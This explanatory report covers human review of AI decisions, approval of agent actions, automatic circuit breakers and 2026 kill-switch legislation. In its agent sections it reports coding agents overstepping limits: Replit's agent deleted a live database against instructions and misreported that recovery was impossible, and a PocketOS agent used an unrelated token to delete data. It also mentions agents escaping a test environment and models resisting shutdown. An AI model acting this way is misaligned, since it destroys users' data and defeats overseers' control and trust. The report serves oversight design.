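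The drawbacks of not using a system depend on what the business would do instead. If loan officers working alone would get 3% of applications wrong, going back to them would mean 300 wrong decisions a month instead of 200. The lender should therefore test its officers on the same past applications as the model. If the model does no better, the lender has little reason to accept its opacity, unless the savings are large and applicants share in them.

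A lender should turn down an opaque model, even one that seems more accurate, if the provider won't allow tests on the lender's own past applications, because the accuracy figures may not hold for its customers. It should also turn the model down if it can't afford to review contested refusals, since applicants would then be harmed by errors they couldn't correct.

A business can also ban a system from some uses and allow others. The lender could let its model approve loans but not refuse them, and send the other 3,000 applications to officers who do not see the score. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours a month, or three to four full-time staff. No applicant would then be refused because of a score that nobody could explain, although the model could still approve reckless loans that harm the borrower. Buijsman recommends against using opaque systems where they largely make the decision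 and people only check it. Under that approach, an opaque model might look for forged payslips while an officer or a scorecard decides who gets the loan.

The lender should make this choice before it signs a contract, because dropping a system becomes much harder once staff have reorganised their work around it. The manager who would get the credit for a launch should not make the choice alone. If the lender declines, it should record why and what would change its mind. For example, a lender that turned down a model because nobody had tested it on students could reconsider once the provider had tested it on them.

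## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Human supervisors catch some of a system's errors, miss many others, and sometimes overturn decisions that were right. They do best when they have information the system lacks and time to think about each case. Most frameworks call for supervision without ensuring either condition, so a business can comply with them and still gain very little accuracy.

### What the law requires, and why

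Under the EU's AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers with enough authority. A lender would struggle to show that a trainee overseer had enough authority if the trainee needed a manager's permission to change any decision.

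Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, or specify what share of errors overseers must catch. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates too much on providers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. For example, the lender, not the provider, decides how many files a loan officer must review each day.

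Lawmakers like human review partly because it seems to protect the public while letting businesses keep using their AI systems. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls the idea intuitive and politically reassuring. Regulators can also require human review for almost any technology without understanding how each system works. Review has a practical benefit too, since a person may notice facts that the system never received.

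Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a business may avoid some EU data protection rights by saying that a person is involved. This gives businesses a self-serving reason to favour human supervision. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic but doesn't remove the incentive.

The best-known critique is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 such policies. Green found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the research suggests that people mostly can't. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. He proposes that government agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they start using a system. A lender could hold itself to the same standard.

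### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the lender has loan officers review all 10,000 of its model's decisions each month, at five minutes each. That takes 833 hours, the full-time work of about five people. The model makes 200 wrong decisions. If the officers catch 60% of them, they correct 120 and leave 80. But if they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors. The lender ends up with 178 wrong decisions instead of 200.

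More generally, if a system makes *N* decisions with an error rate of *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of the correct decisions, the number of errors left is:

*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*]

Because correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones, the result depends heavily on *w*.

| Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors left each month |
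|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 200 |
| 60% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 60% | 1% | 178 |
| 60% | 2% | 276 |
| 90% | 1% | 118 |
| 30% | 1% | 238 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if *w*, the share of correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn, is below *ec*/(1 − *e*). With a 2% error rate (*e*) and a 60% catch rate (*c*), the limit is about 1.2%, or one correct decision in 82. Officers who exceeded it would make the lender's decisions worse overall. A more accurate model lowers the limit, so if the error rate fell to 0.5%, the same officers would have a limit of about 0.3%.

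If an officer costs $40 an hour, the full review costs about $33,000 a month. It results in 22 fewer errors, so avoiding each one costs roughly $1,500, which might be worthwhile for mortgages but not for small personal loans. If the officers wrongly overturned only 0.2% of correct decisions, the lender would avoid 100 errors at about $330 each. The lender should count the applicant's loss as well as its own, since a wrongful refusal may lose the lender only a little profit but leave the applicant without a car she needs for work.

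These calculations treat all errors alike, but a lender may care much more about some than others. Review could still be worth paying for if officers rarely improved ordinary decisions but reliably stopped a few disastrous ones. The lender would need to know that officers did this, and few businesses measure *c* or *w*.

### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

The largest body of evidence compares people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

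The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. They also depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone, but when the person was stronger, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46.

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If the lender's officers would get 3% of applications wrong alone and its model gets 2% wrong, the officers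 are like the people judging hotel reviews, because they are less accurate than the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new, on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure is based on much less evidence. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the results of the two reviews are much the same, although they cover different experiments and different technology.

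Human review did not prevent discrimination in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants performed. The applicants were real people who had applied for a job or loan within the experiment. Some participants had no AI, while others received recommendations from either a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

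The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode both models partly because of their own preferences, including one for applicants of their own nationality. If a lender relied on such reviewers to correct a biased model, its decisions might reflect both the model's biases and the reviewers'.

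Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and follow the system too closely. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, so the results may not match those in a clinic.

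The professionals in the European experiment earned less than they could have because they relied on the AI too little, while the radiologists relied on it too much. Neither group reliably separated good advice from bad. Telling staff to be more sceptical would not solve the problem, because they would also reject more of the AI's correct decisions.

### When people improve on the system

People have sometimes corrected a faulty system at work. In a case Green discusses, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which hotline calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could judge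 the score against information from the call and the family's records.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that judges often override computer-generated risk scores, and that the scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. Researchers have little evidence on when the overrides help. In one study that measured this, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details.

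The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

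Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026, reports the trial's final results. After screening with AI support, doctors diagnosed 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women between screenings or within two years, compared with 1.76 after screening without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18% with AI, just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

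MASAI shows that a well-designed combination of experts and software can outperform experts working alone. No group had its scans read by the software alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists caught the software's errors. The trial also used the software both to sort the scans and to mark them, so its results don't reveal how much of the benefit came from each.

The successes share several features that ordinary review often lacks, including an independent basis for judgement. The hotline staff knew what the caller had said, whereas a loan officer who sees only the model's inputs and its score has little to add. The lender could give officers the applicant's bank statements or let them phone the applicant.

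Human supervision may also work better when people concentrate on selected cases. The radiologists in MASAI gave a second reading only to the highest-risk scans. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those in which both did the whole task, although other differences between the experiments might explain this.

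It also matters whether supervisors find out if they were right. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests can learn whether she had cancer. Some professionals from the European experiment complained in later interviews that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, found a similar frustration among eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but redesigning the screen could not make up for the missing feedback.

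Finally, supervisors need enough time to check the system's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The lender's officer has more time, at five minutes per file, but would still have to review 100 files a day without a break.

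### Approving an agent's actions

Supervising an agent is harder in some ways than reviewing loans, because a single task can involve dozens of actions and each request for approval interrupts the supervisor's other work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks people had set and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

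People who had to approve every action by an AI assistant allowed 40% of the unrequested ones and refused 6% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the unrequested actions they allowed were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

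Two alternatives did no better. In one, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven unrequested ones. People approved those seven 46% of the time. In the other, people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a business shouldn't treat staff confidence as evidence that supervision works. Nobody's own money or files were at risk, which may have made people careless.

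The experiment also had an unrealistically high proportion of bad actions. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions were bad, and a clerk performed as Yan's participants did when they had to approve or refuse each action, the clerk would stop 12 bad actions and refuse about 58 necessary ones. In practice, a clerk who almost never saw a bad action would probably start approving everything, and so refuse fewer necessary actions but let through more bad ones.

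*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems that agents had caused with files. Failures of user review contributed to 105, and in 80 of those the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request for approval did not make clear what the action would do. For instance, a user who lets an agent run a file called "setup" approves whatever the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. It suggests showing people, before they approve an action, whether they could undo it.

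Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A fraudster who wanted the manufacturer's agent to pay a false invoice might first flood the clerk with trivial queries.

AI companies have responded by asking for approval less often. According to the Singapore report, OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This follows the same logic as MASAI, but Yan's experiment suggests that people may approve even a short list without checking it properly.

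People monitor the remaining actions instead of approving each one. This makes sense when each mistake is small or reversible and someone can step in before many accumulate. Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends a $2,000 payment every 30 seconds, and a clerk takes 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. By then the agent has sent 30 payments totaling $60,000. If the payment software held every transfer for two hours, the clerk could cancel all 30. Where delay is impossible, an automatic stop will usually react faster than a person.

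Monitoring can also reveal problems that people miss when they approve outputs one at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. A clerk approving individual payments might never notice that the agent pays one supplier twice at the end of every month, but an analyst with the month's totals probably would.

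### Designing a better review

The lender can reduce wrong decisions further by having its officers review fewer cases. Suppose the 1,500 applications that score closest to the cut-off contain 120 of the 200 errors. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 125 hours instead of 833. If the officers catch 60% of those errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions, they correct 72 errors and add 14. That leaves 142 wrong decisions, compared with 178 if they review everything, because they see far fewer correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn.

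The gain depends on how well the score identifies the doubtful cases. Borderline applications are also hard for people, and if the officers wrongly overturned 5% of the correct decisions on these applications, they would add 69 errors and almost cancel the benefit. The model can also be wrong in cases it scores as clear, for instance when the lender has mixed up an applicant's file with another person's. The officers should therefore also review a random sample of clear approvals and refusals, and any refusal that an applicant contests.

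Planting known errors also helps counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. An officer reviewing 100 of the lender's decisions a day would see about two errors. Airports deal with this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays and telling the screeners afterwards. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. These were visual searches, so the benefit for loan files is uncertain.

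Even if planted errors don't keep officers alert, they let the lender measure the catch rate. If officers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the lender can estimate that they catch 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 75%. The lender should tell officers that it plants errors, include some correct decisions to measure how many they wrongly overturn, and make sure no planted decision reaches an applicant.

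The lender could also have officers decide before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, with 199 participants. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first seems to protect people's independence but does not necessarily improve their judgement. When an officer and the model disagree, the lender would therefore do better to have a second officer review the file than to let the first officer's view prevail automatically.

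There is less evidence on overriding without penalty. In interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a similar reason to agree with the model, because disagreements take longer to write up. The lender can remove that reason by not counting the extra time against her. But the bail study suggests that freedom to override can make decisions worse, so the lender should also check how each officer's overrides turn out. It could then give more of the difficult cases to officers who are usually right, and training or different work to those who are usually wrong.

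### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent a system's errors may still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, the public focused more on the operators' and pilots' mistakes than on the automated systems that had confused them.

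A later case partly fits the idea. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that sets in when people watch automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have braked if she had been watching, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

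The lender could put its officers in a similar position without meaning to. If an officer signs 100 decisions a day and one turns out to be discriminatory, the file will show that she approved it, but not that she had five minutes to decide, could not see how the model worked, and had received no feedback on her last 2,000 decisions. Green worries that oversight policies encourage this, because an agency or vendor can point to the person in the loop instead of defending its choice of system.

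Before holding a supervisor responsible, a business can check whether she meets four conditions that Faas and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and others. She needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. An exhausted officer fails the third condition, and one who loses her bonus for disagreeing may fail the fourth. The manager who set the workload and the bonus should answer for those failures. The lender can make this clear in advance by recording, next to each officer's name, how many files she had that day and who set that number.

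## When should a system stop itself, and do automatic stops work?

Automatic stops work best when mistakes quickly show up in something the business can count, such as payments per hour. They work less well for a lending model, because bad loans take months to appear. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an automatic stop on an AI system in business use, so most of the evidence comes from finance, where firms and exchanges have used such stops for decades.

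### The parts of a circuit breaker

An automatic stop is also called a circuit breaker. A business that wants one has to decide what to measure, over what period, and where to set the threshold. It also has to decide what the system does when the breaker trips, who does the work in the meantime, and what must happen before the system restarts. The lender and the manufacturer might make these decisions as follows.

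| Part | Lender's scoring model | Manufacturer's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Wrong decisions that loan officers find | Total value of payments |
| Threshold | 20 | $20,000 |
| Time window | One working day | Any 60 minutes |
| Action | Stop deciding; pass applications to people | Block further payments |
| Fallback | Loan officers, helped by a simple scorecard | A clerk pays urgent invoices |
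| Restart rule | Someone outside the lending team approves the fix | Two people check the payments and find the cause |

The fallback and the restart rule are easy to leave out. If nobody is ready to take over, staff with customers waiting will be tempted to switch the system back on. If anyone can restart it without finding the cause, the same fault will probably trip the breaker again.

The action can be milder than a complete halt. If the errors were mostly wrongful refusals, the lender could let the model keep approving loans but send every refusal to an officer.

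Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch works only when a person or authority decides to use it. That makes it slower, but it can deal with problems that nobody thought to measure. If the insurer's assistant started insulting bereaved customers, its count of wrong answers about policies might not change. Someone would have to hear about the insults and turn the assistant off, which is one reason bank examiners ask who has the authority to do so.

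### Choosing the threshold

Suppose loan officers check all 500 of the model's decisions each day. At the assumed error rate of 2%, they expect to find 10 errors, but the number will vary by chance. If errors are independent, the chance that the breaker trips on a given day is

P(stop) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *t* to *n*

where *n* is the number of decisions checked, *p* is the error rate, *t* is the threshold, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions from *n*. With a threshold of 20, a model working normally trips the breaker on about 0.3% of days, or once in 16 months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the breaker has about a 53% chance of tripping each day. The average wait is then 1 ÷ 0.53, or about two days, during which the model makes about 20 more wrong decisions than usual.

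| Threshold | False stops | Chance of tripping each day if errors double | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | One every 12 working days | 90% | 1.1 days |
| 18 | One every 75 working days | 71% | 1.4 days |
| 20 | One every 320 working days | 53% | 1.9 days |
| 25 | Less than one a century | 15% | 6.6 days |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 would stop a faulty model less than a day sooner, but it would also stop a model that was working properly about 20 times a year. Staff would soon learn to restart it without checking for a fault. The lender could instead use two thresholds, so that a manager looks into the errors at 15 and the model stops at 20.

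These figures overstate how well the breaker would work in practice, because few lenders could check every file. At ten minutes per file, checking 500 files a day takes 83 hours, about as long as the officers would need to make the decisions themselves. If they check a random sample of 50 instead, they expect to find one error a day. A threshold of five errors then gives the same 0.3% rate of false stops, but if the error rate doubles, the breaker has only about a 5% chance of tripping each day. It then takes an average of about 20 working days to trip, and the model makes around 200 extra wrong decisions in that time.

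A small sample is much better at catching severe faults than slight ones. If a broken data feed raised the error rate to 10%, the same sample of 50 would have a 57% chance of tripping the breaker each day. The lender can therefore rely on a daily breaker for sudden, serious failures and look for gradual ones in monthly totals. It could also count errors over ten days, which would bring the sample back to 500, but the first bad days would then be averaged with the good days before the fault.

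### When errors take months to appear

Most defaults come months after approval, and the lender approves about 7,000 loans a month. If its model began approving reckless loans in January and the breaker tripped only when defaults rose in June, the lender would have made about 35,000 loans in the meantime. The breaker has to monitor quantities that change sooner than defaults do.

One is the approval rate. The lender normally approves about 350 of its 500 daily applications, and chance alone would take the number below 320 or above 380 only about once in 350 days. In practice the number will vary more, because Monday's applicants may differ from Friday's, so the lender should set the limits from its own records.

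Lenders also measure drift with the population stability index, which compares the scores applicants are getting now with those they got when the lender tested the model:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of applicants in score band *i* during testing, and *aᵢ* is the share in that band now. Suppose 30% of applicants had low scores in testing, 40% had medium scores and 30% had high scores. If the shares are now 40%, 40% and 20%, the index is 0.029 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.07. If they are 50%, 35% and 15%, it is 0.21. As a rule of thumb, lenders treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but these thresholds do not measure how much money a lender is likely to lose.

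Drift is only loosely connected to errors. An advertising campaign aimed at students could push the index above 0.25 even if the model scored every student correctly. A fault that swapped applicants' files at random would leave the index at zero, because the same scores would go to the wrong people.

Successful appeals are more direct evidence of mistakes, but they are slow and scarce. If a tenth of the 120 applicants the lender wrongly refuses each month appeal and win, it sees 12 successful appeals a month, too few to reveal a doubling in wrongful refusals within days. Appeals also don't reveal reckless approvals, because applicants have no reason to challenge them. Missed first payments can reveal some of those within a month or two.

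Since each of these substitutes can mislead, the lender should start with a mild response. When the approval rate or the drift index crosses its threshold, officers could check 200 files the next day instead of 50, and stop the model only if they find too many errors. The insurer and the manufacturer have an easier task, because software can immediately check whether the policy clause that an assistant quotes exists, or whether an agent has paid the same invoice twice.

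### The record in financial markets

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software activated old code, which kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. The system made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

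Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which these trades accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average pace that would have passed the limit in about a second. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

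The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control. Knight's controls did not work despite this duty, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

Even incomplete controls can prevent most of the damage. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. They found that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings without scrolling through them.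 Unlike the warnings, which stopped none of the order, the hard limits didn't depend on the trader's attention.

Stock exchanges also halt whole markets. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the second. On three of those days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. But the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

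Automatic stops worked much worse in China. From January 2016 its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a leading index and closed for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. On both days the index fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January.

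Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as a threshold nears for fear of being unable to sell later. Subrahmanyam described the theory in 1994, and a more recent model by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing also predicts that a breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan's daily price limits on individual shares and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of this near the lower one. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, which gave sellers a strong reason to hurry once trading resumed.

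Knight's loss is a closer parallel to AI in business than any market halt, because one firm's software repeated a harmful action faster than people could understand it. A market halt gives traders time to reconsider, but a faulty scoring model will make the same mistakes after a 15-minute pause. The lender's restart rule therefore has to require finding the fault rather than waiting a fixed time.

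People who know about a circuit breaker may change their behavior because of it. Loan applicants usually don't know a lender's thresholds, so they have no reason to rush before one is reached. But customers who learned that the lender's refund agent stops paying at $2,000 a day might all complain just after midnight. A loan officer who knows that the twentieth error will stop the model and leave her with a pile of applications has a reason to count a doubtful decision as correct. Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should therefore count the errors.

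### Limits on agents

A circuit breaker suits a payment agent better than a scoring model, because the agent's most important measurements are available immediately. In the earlier example, a faulty agent sent a $2,000 payment every 30 seconds and had paid out $60,000 by the time a clerk noticed 15 minutes later. A cap of $20,000 in any 60 minutes would block the agent after ten payments, or about five minutes. If the manufacturer runs several agents, they should share one cap, because ten agents with separate $20,000 caps could pay out $200,000 in an hour.

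Other limits can cover the number and type of actions. The manufacturer could restrict its agent to paying approved suppliers, paying each invoice once, and trying a failed step at most three times. These rules catch faults that a spending cap would miss, such as a duplicate payment that stays within the hourly total.

The agent should also have its own login credentials, with no more access than its task needs. If it shares a clerk's login, the manufacturer can't cut it off without locking out the clerk. Credentials that expire every hour limit how long a forgotten agent can keep working. But revoking an agent's credentials can leave a task half finished. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, it may pay again when it restarts, so someone should compare the bank's records with the manufacturer's before restarting it.

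The business should enforce all these limits through software and permissions that the model cannot change, so that no stop depends on the model following instructions.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to a project by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. He had instructed the agent not to make any changes, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit then added the missing limit by separating the live database from the one used for development.

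In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds, according to its founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and the backups were in the same volume as the data. Railway later recovered the data.

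At PocketOS, the agent did all the damage with a single command, so no spending cap or error count would have stopped it. Circuit breakers limit harm that builds up over many actions. If a single action can't be undone, a business needs to withhold permission for it or delay its effect. A token that could not delete anything would have prevented the loss, and a 24-hour delay on deletions would have given someone time to cancel the deletion. Backups in a separate account that the agent can't reach protect the data even if both limits fail.

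### The 2026 debate over kill switches

Politicians have been debating kill switches for the most powerful AI models, mainly because of fears that people could lose control of the models. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that no single switch would be enough. People could intervene at many levels, from the chips and power supply to the network and the software through which a model acts. Different organisations control different levels, and the developer may not control the one where intervention is needed.

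An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator could block one address or many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking a malicious customer's access might be enough to stop misuse of a commercial model, but stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might require several broader measures at once. Broader measures also disrupt more innocent people.

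They suggest that anyone ordering a shutdown should know where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The manufacturer could answer these questions for its payment agent on one page. The manufacturer can revoke the agent's credentials itself, but only the bank can recall a payment, so the page should include the bank's emergency number.

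The leading proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. The lender and the manufacturer would have no duties under the bill, but a large software company that builds its products on someone else's model might.

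The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a serious incident, such as a system's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage. It could also do so if a system resisted a shutdown or pursued goals that its developer did not intend. Companies that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill exempts incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this matters for the July breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended once the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines one kind of exempt testing as taking place in a controlled environment. But the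 wording leaves room for dispute over whether the exemption covers this breach, which drew attention to the bill.

In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes two other House bills from September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, which could be more useful to ordinary businesses than an emergency power over a few developers.

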